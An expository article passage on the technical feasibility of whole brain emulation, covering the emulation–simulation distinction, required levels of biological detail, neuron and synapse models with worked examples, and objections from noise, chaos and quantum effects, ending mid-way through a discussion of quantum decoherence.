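# Whole brain emulation and its technical feasibility

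## What whole brain emulation is and what it requires

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way to build a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would, and for the same reasons. Researchers would record the brain's activity, map its cells and their connections, and run a model built from both. Nobody has done this for the brain of a human or any other mammal. Most practical work is on a worm, a fly and a young fish.

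Whole brain emulation appeared in science fiction, usually under the name "uploading", long before anyone planned it in technical detail. In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, held a two-day workshop on it for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the discussions into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, and most later work starts from it. To guard against loose speculation about a technology nobody has built, they adopted a rule from the writer Nick Szabo that whoever designs such a technology should also list its untested assumptions and the experiments that could prove them wrong.

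Seventeen years later, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what had changed. The project ran for a year and drew on more than 45 outside experts, according to the accompanying announcement, *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*. The report covers five species and leaves out ethics and consciousness. Zanichelli and colleagues guess that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

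### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other cells, and a long fibre, the axon, carries the neuron's own signal away. The cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane by pumping charged atoms (ions) in and out. Pores called ion channels let those ions back through.

When incoming signals push the voltage past a threshold, channels open in a chain reaction. The voltage shoots up and falls back, typically within a millisecond or two. This pulse, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon. One neuron's spikes all look much alike, so the information lies mainly in their timing and frequency. Neurons in the human cortex often average 0.5 to 4 spikes a second when little is happening. Some neurons hardly spike at all. Many in the worm pass on smoothly varying voltages instead.

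A synapse is a junction where one neuron influences another. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical, the neurotransmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and binds to receptor molecules on the receiving neuron. This makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). The effect depends on both the neurotransmitter and the receptor. Glutamate, for example, mostly excites neurons in mammals, but modellers of the fly brain treat it as inhibitory. Synapses also differ in strength, and activity changes that strength. Neuroscientists regard these changes as a large part of how brains store memories.

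A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. The worm's has about 6,200 synapses and the fruit fly's about 50 million. The human neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, has an estimated 164 trillion, and nobody has mapped it. A connectome also leaves out much of a brain's condition at any moment, including the ion concentrations, receptor densities and chemical tags on proteins that Linssen and Koene (2025) mention in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*.

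### Emulation and simulation

Many scientists use the words "emulation" and "simulation" interchangeably. Sandberg and Bostrom separated them, and Zanichelli and colleagues kept the distinction. A simulation matches a system's outputs. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the internal causes that produce them, at some chosen level of detail. ("Simulation" also has a looser use, for the act of running any brain model.)

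Sandberg and Bostrom give a version in symbols. Let x(t) be the state of the original system at time t; for a brain this would include its voltages and synaptic strengths. A rule f turns the present state and the input I into the next state, and a rule g turns the state into an output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X, a rule F that updates the state, and a rule G that produces outputs. It simulates the original if, from a matching start and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original if, in addition, its states can be paired one-to-one with the original's so that F is the same rule as the original's update rule f. A simulation's internal dynamics may be quite different from the original's, with a well-chosen G making the outputs match. Because brains are noisy, Sandberg and Bostrom accept a looser definition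 for them, in which the emulation may drift away from the original as long as it stays within the range of what the original might have done.

The term "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that lets one machine run software written for another. It reproduces what the old processor did to the bits in its memory but does not model the currents in its transistors, because modeling them would not change the result. It is an open question which properties of a brain could be left out in the same way. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* lists eleven candidate levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions.

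Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make up something plausible, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026), Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 project, describes language models in general as brain simulators of a sort, because they replicate some human behaviour with a different architecture. Lifelike behaviour is therefore weak evidence of emulation, and one also has to look at how the model produces it.

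The definition does not require anyone to understand how the brain as a whole produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that a database of the brain's parts, together with the local rules by which each part affects its neighbours, would be enough for the large-scale behaviour to emerge when the model ran. But they add that researchers need some theory to know which data matter, and some understanding of high-level function to tell whether the model is working.

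Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap ranks several levels of success. The lowest are a parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines them, which are useful milestones but not yet emulations. Next comes a model that shows basic brain activity of the right kind, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A "species generic" emulation would display the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the animal. An "individual" emulation would resemble one particular brain more than any other and keep most of its memories and skills. Someone who knew an animal should be able to recognise its individual emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom place consciousness and personal identity at higher levels and mostly set them aside.

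### The three capabilities

Zanichelli and colleagues divide whole brain emulation into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running a model of it in a body. Current mapping methods destroy the brain, so researchers who want both activity and wiring from the same animal must record first.

Researchers record neural activity in living animals by inserting electrodes, or by giving neurons an indicator that glows when the cell is active and watching through a microscope. They can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light and see what changes elsewhere, which shows causal effects that recording alone cannot establish. Modellers use some recordings to help set values that cannot be read from the wiring, such as the strength of a synapse, and others to test the finished model.

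To map a brain after death, technicians preserve it with chemicals, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes.

In the last stage, modellers represent the brain as a large set of equations, with one or more for each neuron, linked according to the connectome. They check the model against recordings they did not use to build it. They can also connect it to a simulated or robotic body, so that sensory input drives the model, the model moves the body, and the movement changes the sensory input. Where the model differs from the animal, something is missing or wrong, and experimenters can use the difference to decide what to measure next.

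The roadmap's own three capabilities were scanning, interpreting the scan and simulating the result, and did not include recording from the living brain. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that researchers could work out what each neuron and synapse does from its appearance in the scan, but they counted this among their main uncertainties, and it remains uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues put recording first, yet doubt that anyone will record every neuron of a mammal's brain in the foreseeable future. Their plan is to learn how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then use that relation to infer function in large brains, where they can measure only structure. If the relation does not carry over, modellers with a perfect connectome of a mouse would still have to guess much of what its neurons do.

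### The minimum for an emulation

On the website that accompanies the report, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, give five conditions for a "minimal brain emulation":

- The model covers nearly all the brain's neurons.
- An accurate connectome, down to single synapses, determines its wiring. Random or merely statistical connections do not qualify.
- It has diverse cell types, since neurons differ in what they release and how they respond.
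- Its neurons are at least point neurons. A point neuron has no spatial shape: it adds up its inputs in a single voltage and fires when that crosses a threshold.
- It runs on the timescale of spikes, which means milliseconds.

This is a fairly low standard. It does not require synapses to change with experience, so an emulation that cannot learn could meet it. Nor does it require neuromodulators, the chemical signals such as dopamine that alter how neurons respond, often well beyond a single synapse. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons sets a stricter standard for what he calls "biologically faithful" emulation, adding the growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulators, a virtual body, and neurons divided into many compartments, each with its own voltage.

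A model can also meet the minimum without being accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat fidelity as a separate quantity, measured by comparing a model's predictions with the real brain. A model that included every neuron and connection of a fly but got most of the synaptic strengths wrong would be a bad emulation, but it would still qualify as one.

In their report, Zanichelli and colleagues set the threshold for a "whole brain" at 90 percent of the neurons in the target brain, and this section uses the same threshold. Their website gives a stricter one of 95 percent of neurons across 95 percent of the volume. How much either threshold requires depends heavily on the animal. The counts below come from the 2025 report, except the worm's, which is the exact figure from the roadmap because the report rounds it to 300.

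| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 in the whole body | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | about 0.08 mm³ |
| Fruit fly (adult) | about 130,000 to 140,000 | about 0.04 mm³ |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420 to 460 mm³ |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1.0 to 1.4 million mm³ |

The fly has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, the mouse about 500 times as many as the fly, and the human about 1,200 times as many as the mouse. About 69 billion of the human neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that plays a large part in coordinating movement, and only 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. A model could therefore leave out more than half of the cortex and still pass the 90 percent test, which suggests that counting neurons is too crude a test for a human brain.

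### Why people want emulations, and what would show they are possible

Neuroscientists want emulations for experimental control. They could stop a modelled brain, inspect any cell, change one thing and run it again. The Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in Seattle, expects such models to help with research on Alzheimer's disease and addiction and with early drug testing. Engineers hope to learn how brains compute so much with so little energy. Sandberg and Bostrom add an economic reason, which is that a brain running as software can be copied, and copyable workers could have immense effects. They also give a personal reason, the hope of a backup copy of oneself. Some people concerned about the risks of advanced AI also want emulations. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that AI with a brainlike architecture would be easier to align with human values, and *Will whole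 brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines whether emulations could come soon enough to reduce the danger.

These motives have no bearing on whether whole brain emulation can be done, and *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* acknowledges that it may be infeasible even in theory. Sandberg and Bostrom listed the assumptions that emulation depends on. A computer must be able to compute the aspects of brain activity that affect behaviour. There must be a level of detail below which the brain's workings do not matter. Scientists must understand the parts at that level well enough to model them, and engineers must be able to build a machine that can run the model. Finally, simulating the brain and only part of the body must be enough.

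Theory bears mostly on the first assumption. The second is harder to argue from first principles, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected researchers to settle it by trial and error. Researchers would model a small piece of brain and compare the model with the real tissue. If the two agreed, the detail left out was not needed there. This requires wiring maps, recordings from living animals, and models detailed enough that researchers can learn from their failures. Engineering estimates of scanning time, memory and computing speed address the question of size. The record of earlier projects shows how well plans in this field have worked when applied to real nervous systems. Where nobody has measurements, researchers use surveys to collect expert judgement, above all on dates. For now, researchers rely mostly on small animals, because those are the only animals in which they can hope to check a whole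 model against a whole brain.

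## How much biological detail a brain model needs

Every brain model leaves out some biological detail. Nobody proposes to model the inside of each atomic nucleus, because nuclei do the same thing whether a neuron fires or not. It is harder to say whether a model can also leave out larger structures, such as single molecules, ion channels, or perhaps even the shape of the neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom discuss this problem under the name "scale separation".

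### Scale separation

Two levels of a system are separate when events at the lower level affect the higher one only through a few summary quantities. For example, a neuron's voltage depends on a huge number of sodium ions, but a modeller normally needs only their concentrations inside and outside the cell, not the position of each ion.

The symbols used earlier to define emulation make this more exact. Let x(t) be the full lower-level state, and let m(t) = s(x(t)) be the summary. The levels separate if there is a rule F such that

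m(t+1) = F(m(t), I)

holds whichever lower-level state lies behind m(t). A modeller can then discard x and run F alone. If two lower-level states share a summary but lead to different futures, no such F exists, and the summary lacks something that matters.

A model can usually predict a system's higher level without simulating the lower one when the two differ by orders of magnitude in size, speed or energy. In a laser, huge numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating field, but physicists can predict the beam from the growth and decay of a few modes. Turbulent water has no such gap between scales, so nobody can predict the large swirls without simulating the small ones.

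Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several levels at which a brain model might be able to leave out finer detail. It might use a simple rule for a synapse's strength instead of modelling its chemistry, or track concentrations instead of individual molecules. They think it less likely that modellers could replace single neurons with minicolumns, which are small clusters of cortical cells. Experimenters have changed an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating one neuron, so a model that tracks only group averages could miss causes of behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if every level depended on the details of the levels below it.

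### The roadmap's eleven levels

The roadmap adapts a ranking of possible models that the neuroscientist John Fiala proposed at the 2007 Oxford workshop. From level 4 to level 10, each level includes everything in the previous level and adds more detail.

| Level | Name | What the model tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the links between them |
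| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Single spikes, firing properties, synaptic states |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins join together |
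| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

In an informal poll of a small group, most participants guessed that a model somewhere between levels 4 and 6 would be enough. Two were more hopeful about more abstract models. Another two thought the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9, but that later ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5 once researchers understood the basics. Fiala considered level 4 the minimum for capturing what makes one brain different from another, but thought that a full account of ion channels and chemical signalling inside cells would probably need level 6 or a more detailed level.

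Models lower in the table need less theory and more data. The physics of molecules is well understood, but a molecular model needs a vast number of measurements and far more computing power. A model at the top needs little data, but modellers have to know what each brain region computes.

### Neuron models, from one voltage to many

The usual model at level 4 is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It treats the cell membrane as a container that fills with charge and leaks. With V as the voltage above rest,

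τ dV/dt = −V + R·I(t)

and when V reaches a threshold θ, the neuron fires and V resets. I is the input current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ is the time constant, which sets how quickly the cell forgets its input. For a steady input that starts at time zero, the solution is

V(t) = R·I·(1 − e^(−t/τ))

Suppose a model neuron has a time constant of 20 ms, a threshold 7 mV above rest, and a constant input that would bring its voltage to 10 mV above rest if it never fired. Starting from rest, it first fires when 10(1 − e^(−t/20)) = 7, which gives t = 20 ln(10/3), or about 24 ms. Raising the threshold to 8 mV delays the first spike to about 32 ms. If the input could bring the voltage to only 6 mV, the neuron would never fire at either threshold.

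A modeller needs each cell's resting voltage, threshold, reset voltage, resistance and time constant, and the strength of every input. Researchers can measure these with an electrode in the cell but cannot read them from a wiring diagram. In their 2024 model of the fly brain, Philip Shiu and colleagues avoided measuring each cell by giving every neuron the same values and scaling all the synapses by a single constant, as Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. Even so, 91 percent of the model's 164 tested predictions matched the experimental results, according to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026).

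The integrate-and-fire model puts the spike in by hand. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley derived it from the behaviour of ion channels, using measurements on the giant axon of the squid:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge. Each g is the greatest conductance of one kind of channel (sodium, potassium and a general leak), and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each follows an equation of the form

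dm/dt = α(V)(1 − m) − β(V)m

where α and β are opening and closing rates that depend on the voltage. A rise in voltage quickly raises m. Sodium then flows in and pushes the voltage higher still. More slowly, h falls and n rises, which shuts off the sodium, lets potassium out and ends the spike. Calculating one spike on a hand-cranked machine took eight hours. To use the model for another type of neuron, researchers must measure the conductance and the gating rates of every kind of channel it has.

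A simpler neuron model can fire as realistically as a more complex one. Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce a comparison by Eugene Izhikevich, who credits the integrate-and-fire neuron with 3 biological features, the Hodgkin-Huxley model with 19 and his own two-variable model with 21. If only the pattern of spikes matters, two variables can replace much of the channel physics. But Izhikevich's variables do not correspond to particular channels, so his model could not predict the effect of a drug that blocks sodium channels.

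All these models give the neuron one voltage. Real dendrites can have different voltages in different branches, and some branches produce local spikes of their own. A multi-compartment model divides the cell into segments and gives each one its own equation:

C_k dV_k/dt = −I_ion,k + I_syn,k + Σ_j g_kj (V_j − V_k)

The first two terms are the currents through segment k's ion channels and synapses. The sum is the current from neighbouring segments, where g_kj is the conductance between segments k and j. A large dendritic tree may need more than 1,000 segments, according to *Neuromorphic algorithms for brain implants* (2025). Zanichelli and colleagues report the more hopeful view that in many situations two to five are enough to capture how the dendrites and the cell body affect each other.

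Microscopy shows a neuron's shape, but the density of each ion channel in each segment is much harder to measure, and modellers mostly infer it. *NOBLE* (2025) takes the reconstructed shape of a human cortical neuron, places channels along its cell body and dendrites, and runs an evolutionary search for conductances that reproduce electrode recordings from the same cell. Such recordings usually cover only one or a few compartments, as *Physics-constrained inference of somatic dynamics from dendritic recordings with sparse somatic supervision* (2026) notes. Modellers of single neurons often assume that channels are spread evenly over the cell, but *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) describes this as usually untrue.

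A neuron's shape may matter in some cells but not others, even within one fly. *The cellular architecture of memory modules in Drosophila supports stochastic input integration* reports that synapses onto certain output neurons in the fly's memory system have about equal influence wherever they sit on the dendrites, so a point neuron could be a fair model of such a cell. But *Multi-output computation by single neuron biophysics in a visual system* gives evidence that some of the fly's visual neurons send different outputs from different parts of the cell, and that neither a point neuron nor a set of independent compartments describes them well.

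### Synapses that change from spike to spike

In the simplest synapse model, every arriving spike changes the receiving neuron's voltage or current by a fixed weight. The modeller needs one number per connection, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. More realistic versions make the response rise and decay over time.

Real synapses also weaken or strengthen over milliseconds to seconds of use. The Tsodyks-Markram model explains this with a limited stock of transmitter. Let x be the fraction of the stock that is ready, and let u be the share of it that a spike releases. A spike then has an effect of A·u·x, where A is the synapse's full strength. It uses up u·x of the stock, which refills between spikes:

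dx/dt = (1 − x)/τ_rec

In synapses that strengthen with use, u also changes. Each spike raises it by U(1 − u), and between spikes it decays back to its resting value U with time constant τ_fac.

Suppose that each spike uses a fixed fraction u = 0.5 of the available stock, the recovery time τ_rec is 800 ms, and spikes arrive every 100 ms. The first spike uses half the full stock. By the second spike, the stock x has recovered to only 0.56 of its full level, so the second response is 56 percent as large as the first. With continued spikes, the responses settle at about 21 percent of the first. A fixed-weight model would make every response as large as the first, overstating the effect of sustained firing at this rate nearly fivefold.

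The full model needs four numbers for each synapse (A, U, τ_rec and τ_fac). Researchers usually get them by recording from two connected neurons at once, which is slow. Neither this model nor the fixed-weight model includes the lasting synaptic changes that underlie memory or the effects of neuromodulators.

### How hard one neuron is to imitate

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured a neuron's complexity by the size of the artificial network needed to imitate it. They fed random synaptic input to an existing multi-compartment model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rat's cortex, then trained networks to predict the model's output millisecond by millisecond.

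A network with a single hidden unit was enough to reproduce an integrate-and-fire neuron, but the pyramidal cell needed seven layers of 128 channels each. The 2021 published version gives a range of five to eight layers, and *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, ELSC, puts the equivalent at 600 to 900 artificial point neurons. Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, which passes more current when the voltage around it is already high, so neighbouring synapses affect one another. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed it, one hidden layer of 128 units did as well as the seven-layer network.

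Beniaguev and colleagues call their figure an upper bound, since a better design might need fewer artificial neurons. It therefore doesn't show that it takes hundreds of them to match every biological neuron, as people sometimes assume. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that matched the same target with about 53,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about 10 million in the original network. A version that first adds up neighbouring inputs on each branch needed only about 8,000. The model keeps some 20 internal variables that decay at different rates, and it lost accuracy with fewer than about 10.

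A neuron model with thousands of equations spiked almost like one with about 20 variables, although a single voltage variable was not enough to reproduce its spikes. This is encouraging for emulation because it is roughly what scale separation inside a neuron would look like.

The seven-layer network scored 0.991 at telling milliseconds with a spike from milliseconds without, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a second contains a thousand milliseconds and often only one or two spikes, so a false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent would add about two false spikes a second, though some of these would be real spikes predicted slightly early or late. Nobody can tell from a single-cell score whether such errors would cancel out or build up across a brain.

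### Different parameters, same rhythm

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder modeled a small circuit that drives rhythmic movements in the stomachs of crustaceans. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model, varying the neurons' properties and the strengths of the synapses. Widely different combinations produced almost the same rhythm.

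If many settings work, modellers may not need to measure every conductance exactly, which would make emulation easier. But a model can then also produce the right rhythm with the wrong settings.

The integrate-and-fire neuron shows the problem on a small scale. In the earlier example, doubling both the threshold and the input, to 14 mV and 20 mV, leaves the first spike at 24 ms, so the two cells can't be told apart from that spike alone. But if each cell receives a further 5 mV of input, the original fires after about 13 ms and the other after about 16 ms. *How to train your neuron* describes the same problem in detailed neuron models, where several sets of parameters fit limited data equally well and may then give wrong predictions under new conditions. Even when many combinations of parameters work, an error in one of them can still matter. Doubling the threshold alone would have silenced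 the original cell.

In *Accurately fitting biophysical neuron models to experimental voltage data enabled by meta-learning* (2026), Ben-Shalom, Kim and colleagues argue that researchers have exaggerated this ambiguity, at least for single cells. They blame the error measures used to compare models with recordings. On simulated cells with known conductances, they trained a new measure so that a smaller error meant a set of conductances closer to the true one. In a simple Hodgkin-Huxley model, the rank correlation between error and distance from the true conductances rose from about 0.55 to 0.97. But they do not guarantee that their method can identify every parameter, and they had an electrode in each cell and could choose the input. Prinz, Bucher and Marder's result concerns the rhythm of a whole circuit, so it is weaker evidence about any one cell.

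### Whether added detail improves prediction

Ben-Shalom and colleagues also tested whether extra detail helps. They fitted a standard multi-compartment model to ten real layer 5 neurons, and their method reproduced the recorded voltages better than the Allen Institute's standard one. Adding more types of ion channel improved the match further. In *BrainFuse* (2026), a Hodgkin-Huxley model tracked the activity of a layer 5 pyramidal cell more closely than an integrate-and-fire model did. Both results favour level 5 over level 4 for this cell type. But a model with more adjustable parts can usually fit a recording better, so predicting something new is stronger evidence than a close fit.

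In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained on a circuit's ordinary activity could predict what happened when light switched part of the circuit on or off. They built two artificial circuits of 500 spiking neurons each and compared two models. One was a generic neural network. The other had spiking neurons that each only excite or only inhibit, inhibition that stays within one brain area, and sparse connections between areas.

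The generic network fitted ordinary activity slightly better but failed when the circuit was perturbed. It misjudged the change in how often the circuit responded by 48.5 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the biological model. Removing the fixed signs or the local inhibition made the biological model much worse, while removing the spikes did not clearly do so. In recordings from mice, the generic network again fitted ordinary activity better but predicted the effects of perturbation worse. The details that helped most were rules about which neurons may affect which others and how, which are simpler to model than ion channels.

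The missing detail can also be in the wiring. *An in silico framework for dissecting the mechanistic origins of in vivo recorded neuronal activity* describes detailed models of one column of the rodent cortex. The models predicted responses in layers 2 and 4 but failed for one type of layer 5 cell. To account for that cell type's responses, the modellers had to measure the connections between columns and model nearly the whole surrounding area.

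*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) argues for much simpler models, because once researchers know that a system is a neural network and know its task, relatively few further biological details constrain the algorithm it uses. That may be true of the features that brains of one kind share, but an emulation of a particular animal also has to capture how that animal differs from others that solve the same task. The level of detail an emulation needs therefore depends partly on which of the roadmap's grades of success it aims for.

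Theory cannot determine how much detail is enough, partly because many of these tests compare one model with another. Beniaguev and colleagues showed what it takes to imitate a detailed model of a neuron, but if that model lacks a process that matters in living cells, imitating it will not reveal the omission. Researchers cannot avoid this problem by simulating a neuron atom by atom. Zanichelli and colleagues note that such simulations cover at most a few microseconds, while ion channels often take milliseconds or longer to open and close. Researchers therefore have to test models against living tissue by trial and error, as Sandberg and Bostrom expected, and the detail needed may differ between cell types and species.

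## Whether noise, chaos or quantum effects rule out emulation

Even a model at the right level of detail would fail if brains do something that no computer can reproduce. Critics have suggested that computers might be unable to reproduce randomness in the brain's parts, chaotic activity or quantum processes inside cells. Another argument, Turing's Wager, is that even if the right program exists, nobody could find it in a reasonable time.

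### Noise

Neurons are noisy because some of their machinery depends on only a few molecules at a time. Ion channels open and close at random, with probabilities that depend on the voltage. A synapse may release no transmitter when a spike arrives, or release some without one. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) cites findings that synapses between certain large cells in layer 5 of the cortex release transmitter for about half of arriving spikes in a slice of tissue, but for only an estimated 10 percent in a living brain.

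A program can imitate a synapse that has a 10% chance of releasing transmitter at each spike. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every spike and simulates a release if the number is below 0.1. Over 100 spikes, this gives 10 releases on average, with a standard deviation of 3. A model that passed on a tenth of the full effect at every spike would get the average right but leave out the variation.

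Nolte and colleagues used random draws of this kind in a simulation of 31,346 neurons, based on data from the cortex of two-week-old rats. Each of its 36 million synapses had two random-number generators, one for release after a spike and one for spontaneous release. Synapses were the dominant source of noise in the simulation. Ion channels opened and closed at random in only 1,137 cells, but Nolte and colleagues calculated that any other source of noise would have to move a cell's voltage by about 1 mV to make much difference.

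Computers usually produce "random" numbers from a fixed formula. Sandberg and Bostrom expect these numbers to be good enough for emulation if the sequence takes long enough to repeat. If they aren't, engineers could attach a physical device that generates true randomness.

The objection is stronger if some apparent noise is signal. In *Misbehaving Machines*, Shores (2011) argues that Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap underrates both noise and analog computation. *Philosophy of the Spike* points out that irregular spikes may be meaningful, because for a given average rate the most irregular pattern can carry the most information. Replacing such spikes with random ones that had the same statistics would destroy that information.

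An emulation can avoid this mistake by using random numbers only for channels and synapses and letting the spikes follow from them. It also has to include the neuron's real inputs. In Nolte and colleagues' simulation, spike counts varied less than they often do in living cortex, and they attribute the difference to signals from other parts of the brain. A modeller who treated that variation as noise would discard part of the brain's activity.

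Voltages in the brain vary continuously, and although computers store numbers with limited precision, they can represent those voltages in steps smaller than the brain's noise. Sixteen bits divide a range of 100 mV into steps of about 1.5 microvolts, while Sandberg and Bostrom put the background noise in electrical recordings from the brain at tens of microvolts. A system with unlimited precision could in theory compute things that no digital computer can, but in a brain noise would swamp the extra digits.

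Noise would be a serious obstacle if random-looking events in different cells were coordinated in ways that affected behaviour and that no workable rule could predict. On analog computation, Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulation on an ordinary computer would be ruled out if there were a clear example of a mental ability that no computer program could have.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If an error starts at size ε₀ and grows at a rate λ, its size after time t is

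ε(t) = ε₀·e^(λt)

Suppose a scan captures the brain's state to one part in a million, and errors grow exponentially at a rate of 10 per second. The errors become as large as the measured values when e^(10t) = 10⁶, which gives t = ln(10⁶)/10, or about 1.4 seconds. A scan a thousand times more accurate would delay this by only 0.7 seconds, so better measurement cannot solve the problem.

There is good evidence that the cortex amplifies small disturbances. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (2010), London, Roth and colleagues recorded from the part of the rat cortex that handles whisker touch and found that one extra spike in one neuron produced about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it connects to. From this they calculated that the voltage of a cortical cell must vary by 2.2 to 4.5 mV for reasons unrelated to any stimulus.

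Nolte and colleagues tested this more directly in their simulation by saving its complete state and restarting it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 ms, the voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as in unrelated runs. When they kept the random numbers the same but added a single spike to one cell, the runs still diverged, though more slowly. Even a tiny pulse of current, which shifted most of the spikes it affected by less than 0.05 ms, eventually made the runs diverge.

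No emulation could therefore predict a person's exact thoughts for long. But the original brain would not repeat itself exactly either if someone could restore it to an earlier state, because random transmitter release would soon make its activity diverge. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's looser definition, an emulation only has to produce a future that the original could have had. Two emulations of one person might name different cities when asked for an example, but both should know the same cities. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest meeting this standard by keeping the model's errors smaller than the brain's own noise.

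They also doubt that an emulation needs the exact pattern of activity at the moment of scanning. People have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity temporarily stopped, and they were still themselves. An emulation that started without this pattern would probably lack only the most recent memories.

London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates, in which case losing exact spike times would do little harm. But exact times may matter when the senses are active. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* reports that over 70 percent of the spikes in one layer were tied to the moment a whisker touched an object, and that the number of spikes varied about as little as is theoretically possible.

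The simulation may reconcile these findings. When Nolte and colleagues fed it recorded whisker signals, some cells fired at almost the same times on every trial, although voltages across the network still diverged. The incoming fibres supplied only 7 percent of the connections onto cells in layer 4 and fewer in the deeper layers, so connections within the cortex must have helped to make the timing precise.

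This precision depended on the balance between excitation and inhibition. When Nolte and colleagues slightly raised the calcium level around the cells, which favours excitation, the circuit began to produce erratic all-or-nothing bursts. A lasting error in a parameter can therefore do more damage than a small error in the starting state, which only leads to a different possible future. An error in this balance can produce activity that the original brain would never have shown.

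Chaos would threaten emulation if errors smaller than the brain's own noise made a model lose lasting traits such as memories and skills. Researchers could test for this by running a model of a small animal many times and comparing the model's range of behaviour with the animal's.

### Quantum effects

Quantum mechanics governs all chemistry, including that of ion channels, but the Hodgkin-Huxley equations describe those channels without it. Quantum effects would be an obstacle to emulation only if they influenced behaviour in a way that ordinary equations and random numbers could not imitate.

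The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff have proposed how quantum effects might rule out emulation. Penrose starts from Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. He argues that mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so human understanding cannot be a computation and must depend on physics that no computer can simulate. A common reply is that his argument requires mathematicians to be sure their own reasoning is consistent, which they cannot be.

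Penrose looked for the missing physics in quantum superposition, in which a system is in a combination of several states at once. He and Hameroff placed it in microtubules, hollow cylinders of the protein tubulin that help cells keep their shape. On their theory, called orchestrated objective reduction or Orch OR, tubulin proteins enter a superposition of different shapes, which collapses by itself after a time

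t = ħ/E_G

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E_G is the gravitational energy associated with the separation between the alternative states. Collapse comes sooner when more proteins take part, and each collapse is supposed to bring a moment of conscious experience. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, explain that the theory at first required superpositions lasting 25 ms across some 20 billion tubulins. A 2014 version requires them to last only a ten-millionth of a second, but across far more tubulins.

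Most physicists' first doubt concerns decoherence, the process by which contact with the surroundings destroys a superposition. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how fast this would happen. If a neuron were both firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would be both inside and outside the cell. A single collision is enough to reveal where an ion is, so with N ions that each collide at a rate Λ, the superposition lasts about

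τ = 1/(NΛ)

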